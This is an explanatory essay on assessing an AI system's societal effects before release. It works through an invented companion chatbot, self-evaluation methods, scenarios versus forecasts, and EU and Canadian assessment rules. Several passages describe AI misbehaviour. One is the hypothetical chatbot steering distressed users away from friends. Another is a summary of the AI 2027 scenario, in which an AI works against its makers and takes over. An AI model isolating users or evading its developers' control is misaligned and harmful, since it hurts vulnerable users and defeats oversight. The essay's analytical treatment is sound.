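# Assessing the societal effects of AI systems before release with automated tools and self-evaluation

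## What is assessed before release, and what "self-evaluation" can mean

Companies usually test AI systems before releasing them. Much of this testing measures skill, such as whether a model can write working code or answer exam questions. An impact assessment, by contrast, is a structured, documented study of which people and institutions a system may affect, how it may affect them, and how severe and likely the effects are, with measures to reduce the harm. Anyone the system affects is a stakeholder, whether or not they use it. A chatbot's stakeholders can include its user, the user's sister, and a counsellor who loses appointments because of it. Before release, assessors study the candidate model, which is the model the developer is considering releasing.

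*Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, distinguishes assessment before a system enters use, which considers potential effects, from assessment afterwards, which can examine actual ones. Pre-release assessment now relies heavily on automated evaluation, in which software, usually a language model, writes the tests, runs them or judges the results. Automation is attractive because software can read tens of thousands of conversations in the time a panel of people needs to read a few hundred.

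### A companion chatbot and one worry

As a hypothetical example, a company develops a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for company. The developer expects 1,000,000 conversations a day, and its one worry is that the chatbot will encourage distressed users to withdraw from other people. All figures for this chatbot are invented.

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, work through a hypothetical case close to this one, in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs gives veterans a chatbot app to use while they wait for an appointment with a counsellor. The harms they foresee include veterans depending too much on the app, lower participation in human counselling, and the department citing heavy use of the app as a reason to cut in-person services. The case contains no measurements, but it illustrates how a chatbot could cause harm well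 beyond its conversations with users.

### Three levels of claim

Claims about an AI system's effects can concern the text it produces, what a person does, or what is available to other people, and each level needs its own evidence. For example, a system might produce a reply that discourages a veteran from seeing a counsellor. The veteran's behaviour changes if he stops going, and fewer services are available to everyone else if a department closes counselling posts.

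| Level | A claim about the companion chatbot | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model outputs | When a distressed user mentions an invitation from a friend, the chatbot advises staying at home | Reading the chatbot's replies |
| What a user then does | Users who get this advice see their friends less often in the following weeks | Following users over time, with a comparison group |
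| What changes in society | Where many people use the chatbot, clubs lose members and towns close staffed helplines | Records of communities and services over years |

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains the bad advice (another invented figure). That makes 100 such replies a day, but we can't infer from that figure how many of the 100 users stay at home, or how many would have done so anyway. A chatbot that never gives bad advice could also draw people away from their friends, simply because it is pleasant and always available. Inspecting its replies would not reveal this harm, because every reply would pass.

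*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, presents a framework with much the same division, into layers called capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In its example, misinformation, tests of a model can show that it tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them and how clearly the application labels synthetic content, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as the institutions that check facts. The capability layer is somewhat wider than "what the model outputs", since it also includes training data and energy use.

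The same group collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested the capability layer; few tested human interaction or systemic impact. That count is three years old and was never complete, but a large recent benchmark also tests the capability layer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) defines 809 metrics of psychological, physical and social wellbeing. A language model plays a teenage or adult user through six turns of conversation with the model under test. A language model then judges whether the tested model showed a beneficial behaviour or avoided a harmful one. Over 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

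Those percentages describe the assistant's side of conversations in which no human user took part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues define their metrics as observable model behaviour and leave the link to measured human outcomes for future work. They also had experts review a sample, and a majority of the experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. This is decent evidence that the judge labels behaviour much as experts would, but it doesn't show whether a teenager talking to the assistant would have been better or worse off.

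Most automated methods measure outputs because software can write a prompt, collect the reply and label it within seconds. A change in somebody's friendships takes weeks and happens away from the screen. Adding people to a test does not necessarily make it measure more than outputs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that people in safety evaluations mostly serve as raters. For example, when Google examined whether its Gemini models raised the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, it asked specialists to judge the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions. The exercise did not measure what a person could go on to do with those answers.

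### The timing problem

Evidence about users and society is easiest to gather once a system is in use, but by then the developer has less room to act on it. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes this problem for technology in general. Early on, makers can still change a technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify the change. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example, retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), is the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everyone knows the effects, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

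*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) restates the problem for AI: policymakers struggle to foresee a system's effects before deployment, and afterwards it may be too late to shape those effects. The effects that become hard to reverse are outside the software. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot in a day, but that does not bring back a friendship that lapsed over two years or reopen a closed helpline.

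Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring for exhaust fumes. Croy argues that predictability comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars, because people could learn from them.

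A companion chatbot in 2026 is closer to the electric car, because earlier chatbots have left records of what people said to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses such records to test a candidate model. The tester removes identifying details from past conversations, has the model write the next reply to the opening part of each, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can then state a rate of misbehaviour before release and later compare it with the rate in actual use. This eases Collingridge's dilemma for claims about outputs, but much less for claims about society, since effects such as the closure of a helpline don't appear in chat logs.

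Besides making technologies easy to correct, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

Environmental law did much to establish the practice of writing down likely consequences before acting. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment", which they do in an environmental impact statement. Technology assessment, which studies a new technology's short- and long-term consequences to guide policy, took shape in the United States in the 1960s, and supersonic transport was among its early subjects.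 Later versions involved lay people through citizen juries, deliberative polls and scenario exercises. Cremer and Whittlestone favour such participation but note that some consultations use the public merely to legitimise a technology somebody has already chosen.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute in New York applied the idea to software that makes or supports official decisions, such as the risk scores that courts use in criminal cases. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drew directly on the environmental statement. They acknowledged that such statements had not ended environmental damage, but credited them with making agencies more alert to it and the public better informed.

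Reisman and colleagues proposed that, before committing to a system, a public agency should disclose the system's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once in use. The public could then comment, and people could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. These requirements would apply however the agency acquired the system. The New Orleans police, for example, received an analytics platform from Palantir free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council than if the city had bought it. Reisman and colleagues contrasted their proposal with the data protection assessments of European law, which organisations need not share with the public and which have no built-in review by outside researchers.

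Others adopted more limited or more private versions of the idea. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) records that the Canadian government began requiring a checklist version from its own agencies, Facebook and Google commissioned assessments of their products' effects on human rights, and a 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required large companies to carry out assessments. AI Now had government purchases in mind, but a chatbot that anyone can download reaches the public without an agency buying it. Release is therefore the decisive point, and the company that wants to release the chatbot is the first that can assess it.

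### Whose self, in "self-evaluation"

Reisman and colleagues took self-assessment to mean an agency examining a system it used or wanted to use. In discussions of AI, "self-evaluation" can now refer to three practices that have little in common.

Self-evaluation can mean a developer's assessment of its own product. The Bipartisan Policy Center distinguishes this kind of impact assessment from an audit, which involves a third party. The developer has the logs and the candidate model, and can change the model if something is wrong. It also has a financial stake in the result. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how fully developers and outsiders report on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77,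 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Some of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because the researchers searched for outside work on these topics but included developers' release reports regardless of what they covered. The scores also measure detail rather than the quality of an evaluation. Still, the accompanying interviews suggest that developers lack a motive to do this work. One interviewee from a commercial developer confirmed that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Even this broad count covers only the properties of models and how they are made. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society because those depend on how someone deploys the model.

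A grader is a model with fixed instructions that labels whether an output shows a given behaviour. In self-grading, the grader is the tested model or a closely related one. The danger is that the grader may share the tested model's blind spots. If training has led the companion chatbot to treat "you don't need them, you have me" as a warm reply, a grader with the same training may well label it as supportive.

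A self-report is a model's own statement of how it would behave, so there are no outputs to grade. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models questions such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the answers with what the models did. Across nine evaluations, these direct answers barely tracked behaviour.

A developer or outside assessor can also use one model to assess another system, which is not self-evaluation if the two are unrelated. The simulated users and the judge in ImpactBench are tools in this sense. So is the "outside analyst" in *Strangers to Themselves*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, that read the record of each tested model and predicted its behaviour. But the tested models included Claude Sonnet 5, a later product of the same company, so within a single study the same analyst can be an outside tool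 for some models and a close relative of others. In a single test run, the developer may organise the test, a sister model may grade the replies, and the report may include the candidate model's own answers to a questionnaire. Someone told only that the chatbot "passed its self-evaluation" therefore cannot tell whose judgement that was.

### From the worry to a release decision

The developer of the companion chatbot would start by turning its worry into a claim that can later be checked, with conditions, a number and a date. It then has to decide what the assessment document must contain, how to score severity and likelihood, and who does the work. A language model can help to list harms and stakeholders that the team has missed. It is easy to ask the candidate model how it would treat a lonely user, or to have a related model grade its replies, but the developer needs to know how far to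 trust each method. Replaying past conversations gives an estimate of prevalence, the share of conversations in which the bad advice occurs. If the advice is too rare to turn up in any test the developer can practically run, the developer can try to extrapolate from the cases that came close. Trials with people, and evidence from the services around them, can help show whether users withdraw and what happens when they do. The developer then decides whether to release the chatbot and, once it is in use, checks the forecast against what happened.

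## Scenario, forecast or speculation: how to state a claim about future harm

The developer of the companion chatbot can state its worry as a scenario, a forecast or a speculative prediction. A scenario is a reasoned account of what could follow if stated conditions hold, without a claim that they will. A forecast gives a probability or number and a date for a defined future event or rate, so that somebody can score it later. A speculative prediction is a claim that a harm will occur, made without stating or supporting its conditions and likelihood.

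Readers can test a scenario by asking whether each step could plausibly follow from the one before and whether the scenario helps someone make a decision. A scenario in which a chatbot's lonely users stop answering their friends' messages may never come true, but it is still worth writing if it leads the developer to check how the chatbot talks about friends. Once a forecast's date has passed, readers can test it by scoring it against what happened.

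"Companion chatbots will destroy friendship" is a speculative prediction. Neither test works on it because it contains no steps to examine and no date by which this should happen. If people still have friends in 2035, someone defending it can reply that the process is taking longer than expected.

### How "if" disappears

A scenario can turn into a speculative prediction within a single sentence. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described this in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, where "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Writers would begin a sentence with a technology that might become possible, then drop the "if" and end with a consequence that demanded immediate attention.

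One of his examples begins with a fair claim, that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates shortened this to the claim that anyone who questions the research is already complicit in murder, without addressing whether the research could succeed.

Another example includes a number and a date but still isn't a forecast. In 2002, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute by concentrating. Four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on such devices included the projection that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann points out that the minutes contained neither a claim that progress would continue at that rate nor any doubt that it would. No outcome in 2020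 could therefore have proved anyone at the workshop wrong. He also doubted that the trend led to speech at all, because steering a device by concentration is different from transmitting a thought.

Nordmann thought such reasoning wasted ethical concern, which he considered scarce, on remote possibilities while technologies already under development went unexamined. He also thought it left people with no basis for judgment, because we can only judge with our present values and circumstances, and those no longer count in the imagined future. He preferred to ask why we should accept a particular promise about technology today.

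He did not object to conditionals in general. People used the claim "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" to ask whether the trend was real and how to stop it, and he remarks that nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

A severe enough harm deserves preparation even when it is unlikely, but defending speculation on this ground requires some estimate of how unlikely the harm is, and "we can't rule it out" is not an estimate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that anyone who pictured the year 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that Bostrom treated a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and asked readers to worry about something that remained "incredible".

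This example no longer supports Nordmann well. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar mentions that even Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, had put human-level AI within two decades, which is before 2050. Nordmann may have been right about the inference, but calling a future incredible is also a claim about likelihood, and it needs support as much as the alarm does.

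### Lazar's reply

Lazar accepts much of the criticism. He thinks many writers on AI have predicted the outcome from the technology alone, ignoring the institutions around it and the people who would use it in unexpected ways. He still defends looking ahead, because some harms will occur before anyone can work out a remedy. A company can now deliver a new model to users around the world with a software update.

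Lazar's first rule is to give up unconditional predictions of how the world will go. He also limits assessment to the "technological horizon", the futures we can reasonably understand from what we know about current AI systems and social, political and economic structures. The assessor then looks for features of a system that make a good or bad outcome more likely in the setting where people will use it. For example, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without direct supervision, will enter an economy where large platform companies already have power over their users. Lazar expects this combination to push towards further concentration of power. He presents this as a hazard, one influence among several, and doesn't conclude that the platforms will end up in control.

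For the companion chatbot, this means asking which of its features make social withdrawal more likely. The chatbot is available at three in the morning and will discuss the same quarrel as often as the user likes. The risk could be higher if the developer has trained it to prolong conversations, and lower if it regularly asks whether the user has called her sister.

I think this largely answers Nordmann's objection about the disappearing "if", because the condition stays in the claim throughout. The assessor also still has a basis for judgment, because the analysis includes present institutions.

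The reply is weaker on scarce attention. Lazar says it is an empirical question whether concern for one problem reduces concern for another, and that future harms may turn out to be the more serious ones. That may be so in public debate, but a team with six weeks until release must choose which harms to test. "This feature makes withdrawal more likely" doesn't help the team choose, because the chance could have risen from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in ten to one in five. The claim is also hard to refute, because the feature may have raised the odds even if users keep their friends.

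Where the horizon lies is also a matter of judgement. Lazar suspects that it includes AI capable of rapidly changing nearly every sector of society, because he thinks such AI will probably resemble today's systems and come from today's leading companies, though he concedes that reasonable experts disagree. A follower of Nordmann could object that Lazar is already starting to treat a hypothetical as a fact. The companion chatbot example doesn't depend on this dispute, since chatbots, lonely users and staffed helplines all exist.

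In the debate over nanotechnology, Armin Grunwald concluded that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that nobody should classify it as applied ethics. A developer can likewise include a far-fetched harm in its assessment if it labels the harm as speculation and keeps it apart from the claims it has evidence for.

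### How earlier warnings turned out

Lazar gives two cases in which writers treated a possible harm as unavoidable. Early critics of the internet and of recommendation algorithms, including Cass Sunstein (2001) and Eli Pariser (2011), imagined that people would end up in filter bubbles, seeing only views they already shared. Lazar writes that things have turned out to be much more complicated, citing Axel Bruns's book *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019). When capable language models arrived, some people projected that synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions. On the 2024 elections, Lazar cites Simon, McBride and Altay's analysis, *AI's Impact on Elections Is Being Overblown*.

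These are brief conclusions about large bodies of research, and the election analysis appeared in 2024 itself, too soon to detect slow effects such as a loss of trust. They are evidence against the claim that the technology was bound to cause the harm, but some people may still live in something like a filter bubble.

Another case suggests that technical progress may be easier to foresee than its social consequences. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an admiring review of his record, lists some misses. He expected AI to first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also foresaw a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. Three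 misses are a small sample, but there is a reason to expect social consequences to be harder to foresee. A capable model provides the means to make propaganda, but for the propaganda to do harm, someone must also choose to make it, and it must reach an audience that believes it.

A predicted harm can also fail to occur because people acted on the warning. Researchers showed early on that decision-making software would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities if organisations deployed it carelessly. They proposed remedies and argued against using systems that could not be fixed. Lazar observes that the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and he credits the warnings. Someone who looked only at the outcome could conclude that the researchers had exaggerated.

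Lazar offers no comparison with a world in which nobody gave the warning, and it would be hard to construct one. Without it, anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the harm. It helps if the original claim was conditional. Researchers can test "Careless deployment will produce discrimination" on a carelessly built system, whatever happens later to the improved ones. The developer of the companion chatbot should therefore keep the test results for the version it decided to change. Otherwise, if users go on seeing their friends, nobody will be able to tell whether the change was necessary.

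### AI 2027, a scenario that people read as a prediction

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the coming years. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027, then improve themselves and pass the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. China steals the leading American company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. When staff find signs that the AI is working against its makers, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

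Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team knew the details were unlikely but wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific story gives other people something to disagree with and build on. The team gave its chosen hypothesis about the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since any specific guess would have been unlikely. They wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

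Many readers still took the year as a prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied the authors had been confident about 2027. That year was close to the one they considered most likely, but Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031.

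Some newspapers then mistakenly reported a delay because they compared the old figure for the most likely year with a new median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and smaller amounts to every later year (invented figures). The most likely single year is 2027, even though she gives an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. The median, the date by which half the probability has accumulated, falls at the end of 2029. A journalist who switches from the most likely year to the median will report a delay of two years or more, even though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

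Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 included predictions that its team could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, and the best model reached 74.5%. It had predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most.

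By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, although the team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure of that. The team also judged the section on mid-2026 somewhat inaccurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in the story.

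The team deserves credit for publicly grading its own predictions, but the result depends on its choice of method. In the first round, averaging over categories of prediction gave figures between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The team preferred categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. It dropped some old predictions in the second round, so the estimates from the two rounds aren't directly comparable. Measuring "pace" also assumes that the world is on the scenario's path and only moving more slowly. The grades cover what has happened so far, so they don't show whether either ending is likely.

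### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because everything in the shorter version must still happen and so must the new detail. Yet people often judge the more detailed story more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports finding this among specialists. He asked experts on Canada, for instance, to imagine in some detail how different futures for the country could come about, including the secession of Quebec. As they did so, they raised their probabilities, and they ended up giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which is impossible. The experts who drew on many ideas, and who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more susceptible, apparently because they could more easily imagine how each outcome might happen.

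A scenario workshop can leave a team more worried about every harm it discusses without teaching the team how likely any of them is. The team can reduce this risk by writing down probabilities before and after the exercise and checking that the probabilities of the alternatives sum to 100%.

Writers can also err in the opposite direction by making a story too uneventful, which Lifland noticed happens if you choose the most likely event at every point. Suppose some upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, independently of other months. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a story that follows the most likely course each month would contain no upheaval. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

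### Rating imagined futures with and without a law

Scenarios take much less work to produce if a language model writes them, and researchers can then ask people to rate them. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used this method to examine Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency obligations such as labelling AI-generated content.

The researchers started with 50 types of harm that generative AI could cause in news and media, grouped under ten themes. Kieslich and Diakopoulos had drawn up the list in earlier work with Natali Helberger by analysing scenarios that people had written. For each type, GPT-4 wrote three short stories set in the United States in 2029. It was then given the text of Article 50 and rewrote each story as if the law were in force. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harm. They removed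 the types that GPT-4 could not portray adequately, which left 39 types and 117 pairs of stories.

The 234 raters lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each rater read three pairs of stories, and six people rated each pair. Half saw the original story first, and the rest saw the rewritten version first. They scored each version from 1 to 5 on four questions.

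| What people rated | Original story, average | Average change in the rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Plausibility of the story | 3.94 | −0.03 |
| Magnitude: how many people the harm could affect | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific the harm is to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | −0.13 |

Severity fell by 0.89 points for legal rights, 0.72 for personal autonomy, 0.63 for labour and 0.56 for politics, although the legal rights theme had shrunk to copyright alone. The falls for media quality, trustworthiness and well-being were smaller but statistically significant. Education, security and social cohesion showed no significant change. For one type of harm, weariness with the media, severity rose slightly in the rewritten stories, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to process, but the evidence for this rise is weak because there were so few ratings.

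The study cannot establish that the law reduces harm to workers or that it does little for social cohesion, because nobody in it encountered a labelled article or lived under the law. In one original story, a reader called Mary cannot get out of an echo chamber of partisan news. In the rewritten version, she sees an "AI-generated" label, becomes suspicious and looks for articles by human authors with opposing arguments. Raters understandably judged this version two points less severe, since Mary is better off in it, but that is because GPT-4 wrote that she noticed the label and acted on it. A policymaker would need to find out whether real readers do the same.

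Researchers could measure the actual effect by randomly assigning people to see labelled or unlabelled articles, then comparing what the two groups believe and read afterwards. Barnett and colleagues describe their results as perceptions, and recommend their method for brainstorming and for deciding which policies merit a more rigorous trial.

Raters also found the original and rewritten stories almost equally plausible, though events turn out differently in them. A high rating therefore shows that readers could imagine a story happening, but doesn't help us choose between it and a story with a different outcome. Asking people whether a scenario sounds plausible is not enough for a developer to learn how likely a harm is.

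### From "destroy friendship" to a number and a date

The claim "Companion chatbots will destroy friendship" doesn't specify which chatbots, whose friendships, how or by when. To turn it into a scenario, the developer has to explain how the harm would happen. One possible version has three steps, each conditional on the previous ones. All the thresholds and probabilities are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
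|---|---|---|
| In the six months after release, the chatbot advises users to stay away from friends in at least 1 conversation in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over the next three months, users who got this advice see friends at least 10% less often than similar users who did not | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Two years after release, the users who got the advice still have fewer close friends than the comparison group | 0.2 | 0.03 |

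The whole chain has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%, even though none of the steps is outlandish and someone who read them as a story might well find the ending believable. The multiplication is correct only because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the third row instead gave the chance of lasting friendship loss among users in general, the product would not be the probability of the chain.

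The 3% is the chance that this sequence of events occurs, not the share of users who would lose friends. The total chance that the chatbot damages friendships is higher, because there are other routes to that harm, such as users being drawn to a chatbot that is simply pleasant company. Assessors who multiply along one route and ignore the rest will underestimate the chance of harm. They can also make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, since ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11.

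The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If the three probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their product would be 0.16, more than five times as high. Because there is so little evidence for the later steps, the developer should report a range.

Even with rough numbers, the scenario helps the developer decide where to intervene. The first step concerns the chatbot's replies, which the developer can test and change before release. If retraining cut the probability of this step from 50% to 5%, the probability of the whole chain would fall from 3% to 0.3%. The developer has far less influence over whether a friendship recovers after months of neglect.

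A forecast needs an event that somebody can check within a reasonable time. The first two steps meet this requirement, and their joint probability is 0.15. The forecast could read: "If we release the chatbot on 1 January 2027, there is a 15% chance that both of the following will be true by 31 December 2027. In our logs for the first six months, at least 1 conversation in 10,000 will contain advice to stay away from friends. An independent follow-up study will find that users who got this advice saw friends at least 10% less often over the next three months than similar users who did not." The developer should also name the people who will run the study and define "similar users" in advance, since the users who get the advice may have been lonelier to begin with. If the developer postpones the release or cancels the study, the forecast lapses and nobody should score it as a success.

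## Setting up the assessment: required contents, scoring and who carries it out

The forecast about the companion chatbot is one entry in a larger document, which also needs to explain what the chatbot is for, whom it could hurt, what the developer has done to prevent that, and who agreed that those measures were enough. Laws and standards differ in how much of this they require, but the parts come in much the same order.

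### What goes into the document

An assessment starts with the system's purpose and the setting in which people will use it. "A companion chatbot" is too vague, because the risk depends on whether teenagers can sign up, whether the chatbot sends the first message, and whether the developer sells it to care homes. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. According to the text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, they must describe the processes in which they will use the system, and for how long and how often. The chatbot's developer should also include uses that it doesn't intend but can foresee, such as a user turning to the chatbot in a crisis at night.

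The next part lists the affected groups, including people who never open the app, such as a user's friends. The groups should be narrow enough to show differences in risk. Suppose 2% of users are recently bereaved and the chatbot makes one in ten of them lonelier (invented figures). Those people are only 0.2% of all users, so the harm would be hard to see in an average over everyone.

The assessment should state which group each harm affects and how. For example, it should list "recently bereaved users follow the chatbot's advice to skip family gatherings", which can be tested, rather than the general topic of "loneliness".

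Severity covers how badly one person suffers, how many people suffer and whether the damage is reversible. Recording these separately helps because a mild harm to a million people and a lasting harm to ten call for different measures. Likelihood needs a unit, such as per conversation or per day, because without one, two assessors could correctly rate the same harm "rare" and "certain". At the invented rate of one in 10,000, the bad advice is very unlikely in any single conversation but practically certain to occur somewhere on any given day.

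Organisations often rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A harm with severity 5 and likelihood 1 then scores the same as one with severity 1 and likelihood 5, although the first could be a suicide and the second a dull reply. The product has no clear meaning because the scales only give an order, and the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. If the developer has a figure for how often a harm occurs, it should record that figure.

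For each harm, the document lists the measures against it, the person responsible for them and the evidence that they work. A result such as "Retraining cut the bad advice from 20 to 4 cases in 200,000 test conversations" (again invented) lets whoever signs the document see how much risk remains, which a description of effort such as "We trained the chatbot to encourage friendships" does not.

The sign-off records who accepted that remaining risk. The European Data Protection Board's draft template for data protection assessments, put out for consultation in April 2026, is a useful model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* describes how the organisation records its data protection officer's advice and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it will process. The organisation then formally decides whether to approve, approve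 with conditions, reject or refer the matter to the data protection authority. The template is optional, but Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* explains that an organisation must consult the authority before going ahead if it cannot reduce a high risk.

Finally, the assessment needs a review date. Because the developer can replace the software overnight, the document should also list events that trigger a review, such as a new model, a lower age limit or a rise in the rate of bad advice.

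### Four instruments and the organisations they cover

Canada has the most mechanical of the main instruments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of 28 May 2026, is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete if they automate administrative decisions, first at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The department publishes the final results, and the score determines what else the department must do.

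Article 27 of the AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and not to the providers that supply it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act must list the system's use as high-risk, and critical infrastructure is exempt. *DPIA, LIA e FRIA*, an Italian guide from Cyber Security 360, shows how unevenly the requirement applies. A public authority that uses AI to select job applicants must carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same software need not. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers must always carry it out.

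The deployer must describe the intended use, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The Article contains no scale for severity or likelihood and no score above which the deployer must stop. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

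None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, along with Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. One of the delayed standards, prEN 18228, covers risk management, including risks to fundamental rights. The draft had still not reached public enquiry in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

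The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, objects in *AI Omnibus* that the delay gives providers a reason to rush non-compliant systems to market. The regulation lends this some support, because a provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type afterwards without further obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

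The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, must also provide a template for a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to make compliance simpler for deployers. The 2026 regulation kept this duty and added that the template must let deployers refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment they have already done. According to Cyber Security 360, the Office still has to prepare the template. Unofficial guidance is already available. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the elements of a model template. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers a five-phase procedure and a questionnaire, mainly for public authorities.

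The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is for companies that build the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. A company that signs must develop scenarios of how each such risk could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with acceptance criteria the company has set. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

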